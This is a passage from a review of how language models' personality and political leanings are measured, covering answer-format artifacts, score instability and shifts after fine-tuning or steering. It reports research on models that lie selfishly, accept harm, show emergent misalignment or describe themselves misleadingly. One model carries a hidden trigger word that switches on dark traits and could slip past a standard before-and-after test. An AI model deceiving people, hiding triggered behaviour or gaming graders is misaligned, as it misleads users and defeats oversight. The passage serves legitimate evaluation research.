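According to this reconstruction, 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis and one affects neither. Both axes are 20 points long, so each economic proposition has a larger effect on average. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points and the social coordinate by 0.47. Reversing one economic answer can therefore move a model's score further than changing the language usually does.

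The economic score is noisier because it has fewer, more heavily weighted items. If a model answered at random, the standard deviation would be about 2.0 points for its economic score and 1.2 for its social score. Averaged over many tests, its scores would fall at the exact center of the compass, because each proposition has two options on either side. A model that doesn't understand the propositions can therefore look like a centrist.

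A model that always picks the first option gets a different false result. In the PCT's usual order, it would score 0 on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the center on the social axis. Agreement moves the economic score left on nine propositions and right on nine, so the effects cancel, but the split on the social axis is 31 to 12. To correct for this, Debevc and colleagues averaged scores over four versions of the test, reversing the order of the answers, the order of their labels, both, or neither. Averaging removes the false social lean, but a model that ignores the propositions then scores at the center and looks moderate.

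The researchers looked at individual answers to distinguish models that answer moderately from models whose left and right answers cancel out. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the center even though its most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic propositions. Half of its answers leaned left and half right, as they would by chance. Gemma 3 27B came much closer to what people mean by a moderate when a prompt told it to be a centrist. Its share of strong answers on economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, while 64% of its answers still leaned left.

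Without a persona, the share of economic answers that leaned left rose with model size, from 50% to 71% across the Gemma models and from 55% to 67% across the Qwen models. A larger model can therefore appear further left than a small one partly because it answers less randomly. An intervention that damaged a model's ability to understand the propositions would pull its score toward the center, as if its politics had become more moderate.

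### How stable are personality scores?

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind on personality questionnaires, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2026). They collected more than two million answers to the BFI-44 and the SD3, mostly from open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. They shuffled the items into 250 random orders and, in a separate test, used 100 paraphrases of each item. They asked one item at a time but normally kept the earlier items and answers in the conversation. Outside the reasoning experiments, the temperature was 0, so the differences came from the input.

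Their main measure is the standard deviation of the answers to a single item across runs. Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had values above 0.3 on the five-point scale. An item that a model answers with 4 in nine orders out of ten, and with 5 in the tenth, has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. This instability is real but fairly small, and its effect on a trait score depends on whether the items vary together. The average of nine such items has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 if they vary independently, but 0.3 if they all rise and fall together. Some effects were larger. An extended version of *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) reports that reordering caused variation of up to 20% of the measurement range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

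Larger models gave more consistent answers, but also more extreme ones. They scored higher on traits such as agreeableness and lower on the dark triad, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that the greater consistency may partly be a ceiling effect, because an answer already at the end of the scale can move in only one direction.

Tosato and colleagues found that models answered less consistently when they reasoned first. This held across the model families the researchers tested, including Claude, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. Yet with reasoning, most of the models whose probabilities were available gave their final answers a higher probability. The researchers suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run, then assigns high probability to the answer that follows from it. A high probability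 on the chosen answer is therefore poor evidence that another run would give the same one. These experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling contributed to the variation both with and without reasoning.

Keeping earlier items in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but made the four larger models more consistent. The larger models may be better at matching their previous answers, which would reduce the noise without making the score more accurate. Long conversations do not always disturb self-reports, since models with persona prompts in *Stable Personas* (2026) described themselves almost identically after six and eighteen turns.

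For the four large models, rewording the items also had more effect than reordering them, while the smaller models showed no clear difference between the two. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that rewriting the questions moved scores more than adding a line of role-play framing.

Persona prompts changed the amount of noise as well as the scores. A Buddhist monk persona made the answers more consistent, and a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia made them less consistent. Tosato and colleagues propose that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment, meaning harmful or unintended aims. Their results support this only weakly, since an antisocial persona, which seems closer to what safety researchers worry about, did not significantly change the variation. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*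 (2026), fine-tuning also changed the noise, reducing the standard deviation of Big Five scores by about 15% to 33%.

Tosato and colleagues found that questionnaires adapted for chatbots were no more stable than the human originals. They rewrote the items that assumed a human respondent, because asking about things a chatbot doesn't have, such as moods and a social life, might explain the instability. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", and a statement about saying anything to get what one wants became "Truth is secondary to reaching a goal". The 2025 version of the paper reported that the adapted questionnaires were less stable, but the difference was not significant in the final version (p = 0.286).

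This makes it unlikely that most of the problem comes from using items written for humans that are odd when given to a model. But the comparison is rough, because some of the rewritten items measure something else. For example, "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question", which describes a fault more than a form of agreeableness. Tosato and colleagues call the adapted versions a preliminary check that needs further validation.

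### What averaging over formats can fix

A common response to unstable answers is to take more measurements and average over many formats. Debevc and colleagues reject single runs of the PCT but argue that averages over their 300 configurations give stable estimates with a reasonable amount of computing. All of their direct multiple-choice testing on the PCT took about 40 hours on one graphics processor. The written replies took about 672 hours, so averaging over more realistic formats requires much more computing.

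The case for averaging depends on what kind of error the formats introduce. The score under format f can be written as

score(f) = trait + b + e(f)

where b is a bias that all the formats share and e(f) is an error specific to one format. If the specific errors are independent, averaging over n formats divides their standard deviation by √n. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten formats is typically off by about 0.32 points and the average of 300 by about 0.06. The bias b stays the same however many formats the researcher adds.

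Averaging also removes a bias that the researcher can reverse, such as a preference for the first or last answer option. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that flipping the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study then used each order for half of the samples, so that any such preference would largely cancel out.

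For other biases, it helps to look at the direction of the differences. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares two prompts by the size and sign of the difference between their scores. If one prompt raises a score by 0.4 in half of the comparisons and lowers it by 0.4 in the rest, the average size is 0.4 but the average signed difference is zero, and more measurements will help. If it raises the score by 0.4 every time, averaging the two prompts only gives the midpoint between their scores, which may not match the trait's actual level.

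Röttger and colleagues' comparison of multiple-choice and written answers shows that averaging over prompts does not remove a bias the prompts share. For each proposition, they took the majority answer over ten prompts in each format, which evened out much of the effect of wording. The two formats still disagreed on about a third of the propositions, always in the same direction. Adding a thousand more multiple-choice prompts would not have closed this gap, because they would all share the same format. The written format may have its own bias, so neither set of answers is necessarily the true one.

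*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the PCT by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of political questionnaires. This agreement makes it less likely that the lean comes from a few peculiar propositions. But if the questionnaires all require a choice among fixed answers, they could agree because they share a bias. When GPT-3.5 and Mistral responded to economic propositions in writing instead of choosing a fixed answer, at least two-thirds of the answers that changed went from left to right, so the size of their left lean depended partly on the format.

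An average also depends on which formats the researcher chooses. Debevc and colleagues give Slovenian and English equal weight, although far more people use these models in English. They therefore describe their result as a model's position under a specified design, and don't claim to have found its hidden ideology.

A shared bias cancels out in a before-and-after comparison if the intervention leaves it unchanged. But if fine-tuning makes a model more likely to agree with any statement, the bias changes too, and researchers who average over 300 formats will measure that change very precisely and mistake it for a change in the trait.

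## What personality shifts have been found after training?

Instruction training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, makes models describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Narrow fine-tuning, which uses a small set of similar examples, has raised dark triad scores by more than a point on a five-point scale. It is harder to tell whether the training changed a model's general tendencies or only how it answers questionnaires.

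### From base model to assistant

Han and colleagues compared six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep working toward a goal. The instruct models scored higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ significantly.

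The statistical test behind these results worked backward. It was a logistic regression, which used a set of trait scores to predict whether they came from a base model or an instruct model:

log(odds of instruct) = a + 1.48 × openness - 1.20 × neuroticism + 0.74 × agreeableness + ...

The odds are the probability that the scores came from an instruct model divided by the probability that they came from a base model. Each trait is measured in standard deviations from its average. Since e^1.48 is about 4.4, raising openness by one standard deviation, with the other traits unchanged, multiplies the odds by 4.4. The same increase in agreeableness roughly doubles the odds, and in neuroticism it multiplies them by 0.3.

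These coefficients measure how well each trait distinguishes the two kinds of model, not how far training moved it. If two traits rise together, one adds little to the prediction and can have a small coefficient even if it shifted a lot. Conscientiousness may therefore have changed more than its coefficient suggests. The evidence for agreeableness is the weakest of the three, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

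It is unclear how much steadier the instruct models' answers became. In their introduction, Han and colleagues report that variability fell by 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but in a figure caption they give the drop as 60% to 66%.

The traits also became more closely linked. Only conscientiousness and agreeableness predicted self-regulation among base models, but all five traits did among instruct models. Extraversion had the largest coefficient, although human studies disagree about whether extraverts have better self-control. Training may have produced a more coherent personality, or the models may have learned which answers make a good impression, which would raise all the attractive traits together. In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Han and colleagues call the trained models' self-descriptions more socially desirable.

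Some of the difference may exist because the base models barely responded to the items. Random answers average 3 on every trait, so training that taught a model to follow the questionnaire would move its scores away from 3, even if the model had no such trait before training. The base models were given a different prompt, which makes this explanation hard to rule out.

Instruction training usually has several stages, and comparing the model before and after training can't show which stage caused a change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines the stages of OLMo-3 7B's instruction training, using activation steering instead of a questionnaire. The first stage trains the model on example replies. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on pairs of replies, one marked as better. The third rewards answers that a program can check. Steering directions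 computed from the base model, for traits such as evil, still worked on the finished assistant, but DPO weakened their effect more than the other stages did. A low score on an unpleasant trait may therefore mean that training suppressed the trait without removing it.

Fine-tuning can make a model's questionnaire answers more consistent without making them match the intended personality. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* describes five models fine-tuned on about 2,100 personal essays, each labeled high or low on each of the Big Five traits, which gives 32 possible profiles. The models' answers became less variable, but when the researchers asked for each profile in turn, no fine-tuned model reproduced more than two. Guessing would get one right on average, and a Gemma 7B model without the fine-tuning got three. Including questionnaire items in the training data did not improve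 the results.

### Training on dark-trait questionnaires

A questionnaire can also supply the training data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models this way, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They did this to create model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the problem.

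Each training example asked how the model would respond to a statement from an existing questionnaire about one dark trait. The answer was always "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever indicated more of the trait. The Machiavellianism set had 36 items, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64, although OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy items for the GPT models. A fourth set combined all three. The researchers changed some statements so that half the answers were "strongly agree", which should keep a model from just learning to agree. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers.

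They then gave each model the SD3 five times at temperature 1. The table shows the average scores and the score a model would get by answering 4 to every item.

| Models | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Trained on Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Trained on narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Trained on psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
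| Trained on all three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |
| Calculated: 4 on every item | 4.00 | 3.33 | 3.56 |

Scores on every dark trait rose by at least 0.79 points, whichever set the models trained on. The light versions' scores fell, averaging 1.89 over the whole test, compared with an average of 2.51 across the original models' three scores.

The choice of dark training set had much less effect than training on dark answers at all. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, and training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores more than training on psychopathy did. Lulla and colleagues relate this to human personality, where the dark traits share a common core and Machiavellianism is more closely linked to psychopathy than to narcissism.

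The fine-tuned models also answered differently on moral dilemmas and deception tasks. In a congruent dilemma, a harmful act breaks a rule against causing harm and also leads to a worse outcome. In an incongruent one, the act breaks the rule but leads to a better outcome. In the deception tasks, the model chose what to tell another player about a payment. In three trials, the model could gain by lying at the other player's expense, and three tested whether it would be honest when that helped the other player.

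| Training set | Harm accepted, congruent | Harm accepted, incongruent | Selfish lies, out of 3 | Helpful honesty, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 | 2.41 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
| Calculated: random choices | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

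Training on the combined set roughly doubled the acceptance of harm in congruent dilemmas, from 22.3% to 44.3%. The dilemmas are hypothetical, but answering them requires deciding a case instead of giving a self-description.

### A new character or a new answering habit?

Lulla and colleagues' results could mean either that training gave the models a darker character or that it taught them an answering habit. A change in character should appear even in tests that look nothing like the training examples, whereas the effect of a habit should depend on the format.

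A tendency to agree would explain why Machiavellianism always scored highest, since that part of the SD3 has no reverse-keyed items. The average scores of the models trained on psychopathy are all within 0.11 points of what a model would get by answering 4 to every item. The match could be a coincidence, because the seven models varied a lot. The balanced training answers are also evidence against a tendency to agree, as are the light versions, which learned the same format but scored lower. Separate averages for the ordinary and reverse-keyed items would show whether the models tended to agree regardless of content.

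Less careful answering could explain part of the change in the other tasks. Acceptance of harm in the congruent dilemmas moved from 22.3% toward the 50% that random choices would give, and all four dark versions told close to 1.5 selfish lies out of three, which random choices would also give. But random choices would not raise acceptance of harm in the incongruent dilemmas from about 50% to 70%, and they would bring SD3 scores to about 3, while the observed scores were close to 4. A habit of saying yes to the proposed action could raise both dilemma scores. A researcher could check for this by rewording each dilemma so that "yes" meant refusing to cause harm.

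Lulla and colleagues argue that the models generalized, since the SD3 shares no items with the training sets, but the subjects are very close. The narcissism set trains a model to reject "I am not sure if I would make a good leader", and one SD3 item is about whether others regard the respondent as a born leader. The training answers were also short and fixed, and the tests required a number or one of two choices. The researchers acknowledge that the models overfit to these short answers, learning the training format too closely, and became worse at following instructions generally.

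They also used a system prompt that described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to show the patterns in its earlier answers. They meant this to discourage narrow copying, but it also makes the intervention partly a persona prompt. A model could follow that instruction by choosing whichever answer best fits the character the training data implies.

The results on empathy are harder to explain as a habit of giving unpleasant answers. The researchers used a 36-item questionnaire that separates understanding other people's feelings from caring about them. Machiavellian training cut the average score on the items about enjoying others' pain from 4.64 to 2.39, where a lower score means more enjoyment. The score for understanding feelings barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.63, and narcissism training raised it to 4.16. A habit of giving unpleasant answers would have lowered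 both scores, so the results suggest that the training activated a recognizable character, although they are still self-reports.

The researchers had also tested 318 people, and they present the language models' patterns as similar to the human ones, but this comparison is weak for narcissism. Their statistical model for predicting a person's narcissism from the other measures did slightly worse on new people than giving everyone the average score. The narcissistic language models lied most often, and lying was one of the stronger predictors of narcissism in people, but that predictor isn't a reliable standard because the statistical model it came from failed on new people.

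Training on harmless data can raise dark triad scores too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school math problems and scored it on the dark triad items of the 2022 model-written battery. With small amounts of training text, most changes stayed within the margin of error. With 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions clearly increased the probability of dark triad answers.

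The training method affected the scores even when the subject was the same. The scores barely changed when Vennemeyer and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs. They were also stable under ORPO, which combines example replies with a comparison between better and worse ones, but rose under DPO, which uses only the comparison.

The score may have shifted because the model became less decisive. If it had previously rejected most dark statements, uncertain answers would bring its score closer to 50%. General damage to the model seems less likely, because its results on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed largely stable. In either case, a study of harmful training data needs a comparison model trained on a similar amount of neutral data. Lulla and colleagues did not have one. However, their largest training set contained only about 140 short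 examples, so the amount of text probably does not explain the much larger shift they found.

### Training without questionnaire answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example, such as code with security flaws, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. It offers a stricter test because the training data contains no personality items, so if the model's questionnaire scores also change, it can't have learned those answers directly.

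In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effects of the first training.

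At each stage, researchers asked the models to rate themselves on six pairs of opposite traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. On a scale from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned), the average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the bad training, then fell to 0.19 after the correction. The models answered in four formats. In one, they replied to an unrelated question in either of two languages, each representing one trait in the pair. The format affected the size of the shift. Models trained on trivia rated themselves most misaligned when choosing between two words and least misaligned when giving a number.

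Results were less consistent on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, a standard values questionnaire with 36 items about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Vaugrante and colleagues rescaled the answers so that negative numbers meant agreement with the original model's moral leaning and positive numbers meant the opposite. Training on wrong trivia moved the average from -0.17 to 0.09, but training on insecure code moved it to -0.29. By this measure, training on insecure code strengthened the original leaning, even though the models' harmfulness in a separate test rose from 0.07 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

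The researchers attribute some of this inconsistency to ambiguous items. The code-trained models also often produced random or irrelevant output, such as programming instructions. A questionnaire designed for people may therefore miss a change in a model that no longer answers every item sensibly.

The reversal after corrective training suggests that the self-ratings reflected something broader than a fixed set of answers. But Vaugrante and colleagues caution that a model trained on bad examples may only learn to describe itself as misaligned, without being able to assess its own behavior.

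Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) later tested how consistent this villain-like character is. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model whether it more closely resembled an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned description.

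The models in the second group still gave harmful answers to 65% to 97% of the questions when the researchers took the worst of ten replies to each. When asked which of two replies it was more likely to write, the insecure-code model picked its own 97% of the time if that reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. In a preliminary analysis of the models' activations, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so training can change one without changing the other much.

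Self-ratings on a scale detected a change in these models that a choice between two descriptions did not. The ratings averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A graded scale can record a partial shift that a two-way choice misses, but here it still understated the difference in behavior.

A trained trait may also stay hidden until a particular word appears in the prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model trained on unsafe data together with an invented word that acts as a trigger. On TRAIT, the situational test built from the BFI and the SD3, the model scored low on all three dark traits without the trigger, but nearly at the top of the scale when the trigger was in the system prompt. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also fell with the trigger, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness changed little.

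A general preference for high-trait answers would have raised all eight scores, so this mixed pattern looks more like a change of character. The model's dark triad scores were low without the trigger, so a researcher who left the trigger out and gave the same test before and after training could have concluded that the training had done no harm.

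## What do political tests show after a model has been changed?

Training on neutral data can change a model's political scores, just as training on school math problems raised dark triad scores. In a study of four chat models, fine-tuning on neutral text shifted results on the Political Compass Test (PCT) about as often as fine-tuning on political text. A shift after political training is therefore weak evidence that the model absorbed the politics of its training data.

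### Neutral and political training data

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned instruct models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They chose a neutral dataset and a political one for each of four tasks.

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Movie reviews, labeled positive or negative | News articles, labeled left, center or right |
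| Conversation | General conversations | US voters discussing politics with language models |
| Question answering | Math problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarization | Scientific papers | Political news |

The neutral datasets are controls. Training on either movie reviews or news articles teaches a model to reply with a label, so a new answering habit should affect both versions. If only political content can change a model's politics, the versions trained on neutral data should score the same as the original model.

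This gave nine versions of each model, the original and eight fine-tuned ones. Each version took the PCT with ten wordings of the question and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature. That should have produced 2,880 results, but some fine-tuned models left some propositions unanswered. Kamal and colleagues discarded the incomplete tests, leaving 2,693.

Because wording affects PCT scores, the researchers needed to separate its effect from that of fine-tuning. They used a two-way analysis of variance, which treats each score as a sum:

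score = overall average + prompt effect + fine-tuning effect + interaction + error

The interaction is the part of the fine-tuning effect that depends on the prompt. Suppose the original model scores -4 on the economic axis with one prompt and -2 with another, while the fine-tuned model scores -1 and -3. Fine-tuning moved the score three points to the right with the first prompt and one point to the left with the second, which averages to one point to the right. A researcher who used only one of the prompts would see only that prompt's shift. The analysis tests whether each effect is large compared with the unexplained variation. Where the data did not meet the usual assumptions, Kamal and colleagues used a rank-based version.

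Four models and two axes gave eight analyses. The prompt had a significant effect in all eight, and fine-tuning had one in seven. The interaction between prompt and fine-tuning was significant in four, all for Gemma and Mistral, so for these models the measured shift depended on the prompt's wording.

Falcon's economic score was the exception for fine-tuning, and it shows a weakness of this analysis. Opposite shifts can cancel out because all eight fine-tuned versions are pooled. Fine-tuning on math problems moved the score 1.12 points one way, and fine-tuning on political questions and answers moved it 0.58 points the other way.

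The researchers therefore also compared each fine-tuned version with its original. The table shows the share of the four tasks on which the score changed significantly.

| Model | Social axis, neutral data | Social axis, political data | Economic axis, neutral data | Economic axis, political data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Falcon | 100% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
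| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training on neutral data produced a significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons, and training on political data did so in 24. The paper's detailed results support only two of the three significant social shifts counted for Falcon after political training, which would lower the political total to 23. At least six of the shifts after neutral training are borderline, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, but the rest are clearer.

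The shifts were also similar in size. Across 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, neutral data moved the social score by an average of 0.83 points and political data by 1.01. On the economic axis, the averages were 1.26 and 1.24. In some cases, neutral data caused the larger shift. Math problems moved Llama's economic score by 3.20 points, while political questions and answers moved it by only 0.40. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.28 points, compared with 2.36 for political news.

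Kamal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8 Values test, another online political quiz. It gives percentages on four axes: equality or markets, nation or globe, liberty or authority, and tradition or progress. Neutral data produced significant shifts in 45 of 64 comparisons and political data in 52, so political data had a small lead this time. Mistral's equality score moved by 20.6 percentage points after training on math problems.

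### What caused the shifts?

Kamal and colleagues argue that the models' shifts are a reason to doubt the tests, because reading mathematical formulas would not change a person's politics. This is plausible, but fine-tuning changes a model far more directly than reading changes a person. The researchers also argue that their training method should not affect political leanings because it changes so few parameters. But the same method raised Mistral's accuracy at labeling news articles from 44% to 85%, so changing few parameters can still have a large effect on behavior.

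As with the dark triad training, the shifts could reflect a change in the models' tendencies or only in how they answer test questions. The discarded tests suggest that format had some effect, since some fine-tuned models had trouble answering at all.

Neutral and political training data both often move the scores, but not necessarily in the same direction or by the same amount. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that the two kinds of data do not lead to different shifts. On the social axis, the versions trained on neutral data differed significantly from those trained on political data in 13 of 15 combinations. For example, movie reviews moved Gemma's social score by 0.35 points and news articles moved it by 2.00. Political content may explain such differences, but the datasets also differ in style, length and difficulty.

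The political datasets were also not chosen to promote one side. A model can learn to label articles as left or right without adopting either view, so the study doesn't test whether partisan text moves a model toward the position the text favors. Earlier work by other researchers found that even a modest amount of partisan text can have this effect.

Its statistics also make the results look more certain than they are. Each fine-tuned version comes from a single training run, but the analysis treats its 80 or so test results as separate observations. Temperature had almost no effect on the scores, so many of these results are near copies. If the eight results for each prompt were exact copies, there would be only ten independent scores per version, and the true standard error would be √8, or about 2.8, times the calculated one. More tests would not solve the main problem, which is that a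 second training run on the same data might shift the score differently.

The researchers trained each model three times on the scientific summaries, but they compared the runs on summary quality, not political scores. Quality varied between runs, with Falcon's three scoring from 0.20 to 0.48 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference.

All four models were small and heavily quantized, to 4 bits. To check whether quantization mattered, Kamal and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, both in 4-bit form and at full precision. Fine-tuning changed the scores of both versions, which they took as support for their conclusion. But after training on movie reviews, the two versions' social scores moved in opposite directions, by 3.78 points in the 4-bit model and 4.11 points in the full-precision one. Quantization barely affected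 the unmodified models that Debevc and colleagues tested, so it may matter more after fine-tuning.

Despite these problems, the study shows that political training needs the same kind of neutral comparison as training on harmful data.

### Political steering

Activation steering can also move a model's PCT answers in a chosen direction. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another.

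They first trained a simple classifier on the output of each head to distinguish liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 examples of each. The best classifier was right 90% of the time. They then selected the 256 heads whose classifiers did best, a quarter of the total, and computed the difference between each head's average activations on liberal and conservative texts. While the model answered the PCT, they changed the output of each selected head:

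new output = old output + α × σ × v

Here v is the direction from conservative to liberal (or the reverse), σ is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α is the steering strength, which was 25 in the main test.

In English, steering moved the model's average position toward the intended side across 11 wordings of the question. The steering directions came from English texts but also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues plot these shifts on the compass without giving their size in points, so they are hard to compare with the effect of rewording a prompt.

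Steering the model in opposite directions moved its score in opposite directions, which is better evidence of a political effect than a shift after a single fine-tuning run. If steering had only damaged the model, both directions would probably have moved the score the same way, most likely toward the center.

However, the damage was serious in some languages. When the researchers steered the model toward liberal answers in Turkish, the average number of unusable replies rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. The compass position then depended on the remaining 29 or so answers, less than half the test. In English, the average stayed below two at every reported steering strength for this set of heads. A political shift in Turkish may therefore look like one in English on the compass but be much less reliable.

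### Political persona prompts

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* measured the effect of persona prompts on a much larger scale, giving the PCT to seven instruct models that each played 200,000 short personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Even without political labels, the choice of persona affected a model's position, which was on average 0.76 to 1.57 points from the center of all its positions, depending on the model.

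The researchers then added "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to every persona. The table shows how far this moved each model's average position. Positive numbers are moves to the right or toward authoritarian answers. The last column gives the average movement, in either direction, when they only reworded the prompt.

| Model | "Left-libertarian": economic, social | "Right-authoritarian": economic, social | Rewording: economic, social |
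|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.68, -1.25 | +1.42, +2.66 | 0.39, 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | -0.74, -0.95 | +4.52, +3.71 | 0.52, 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.83, -0.40 | +1.59, +1.36 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12, -1.09 | +1.82, +1.83 | 0.40, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | -1.02, -1.90 | +4.67, +7.18 | 0.40, 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -0.90, -1.89 | +5.20, +6.87 | 0.45, 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | -1.77, -2.35 | +5.55, +6.88 | 0.11, 0.31 |

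The "right-authoritarian" label moved every model in the intended direction. In the three largest models, the social shift was at least 11 times the movement caused by rewording, which is too large for wording noise to plausibly explain.

The "left-libertarian" label had smaller effects, partly because the models already leaned that way. It also moved three of the small models to the right on the economic axis, possibly because many people associate the word "libertarian" with free markets. If so, the models were responding to the label, but not as the compass defines it. Mistral's social score shifted by 1.25 points, less than the 1.51 points that rewording alone produced.

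Even the largest shifts show only that a model can work out which answers fit a political label, not what it would do without the label.

### Measures built on realistic requests

People often ask a chatbot to explain a policy or write an argument, but rarely to rate 62 propositions. Its explanations and arguments can favor one side in ways that a multiple-choice test would miss. AI companies have built evaluations that use these kinds of writing and explanation requests.

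OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, whose wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged one includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

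A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each reply for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The bias score runs from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or slightly slanted questions and more on charged questions, especially liberal ones. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

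This evaluation can detect a model that has no clear position of its own but adopts the user's, which a compass score can't do because every proposition comes with the same neutral instruction. However, its score doesn't show the direction of the bias, so two models with equal scores could favor opposite sides. The exact scores also depend on a strict grader, which found some bias even in the replies OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity. OpenAI built the evaluation to train its models as well as test them, so a score could improve partly because a model has learned to write replies that the grader rates well.

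OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in normal use show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could show signs of bias under this estimate.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and compared the replies within each pair. The two prompts in a pair approach an issue from opposing sides. One might ask for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and the other for an essay defending a Republican one. The main score is the percentage of pairs that receive equally helpful and well-argued replies. Separate scores measure how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

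Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The conditions differed, because Claude had a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

Paired requests can show that a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. A Political Compass Test score doesn't measure how well the model helps each side, and a model could lean strongly to one side on the test and still write equally good essays for both. However, the even-handedness percentage from paired requests doesn't show which side got the better reply, or what position the model would take if asked.

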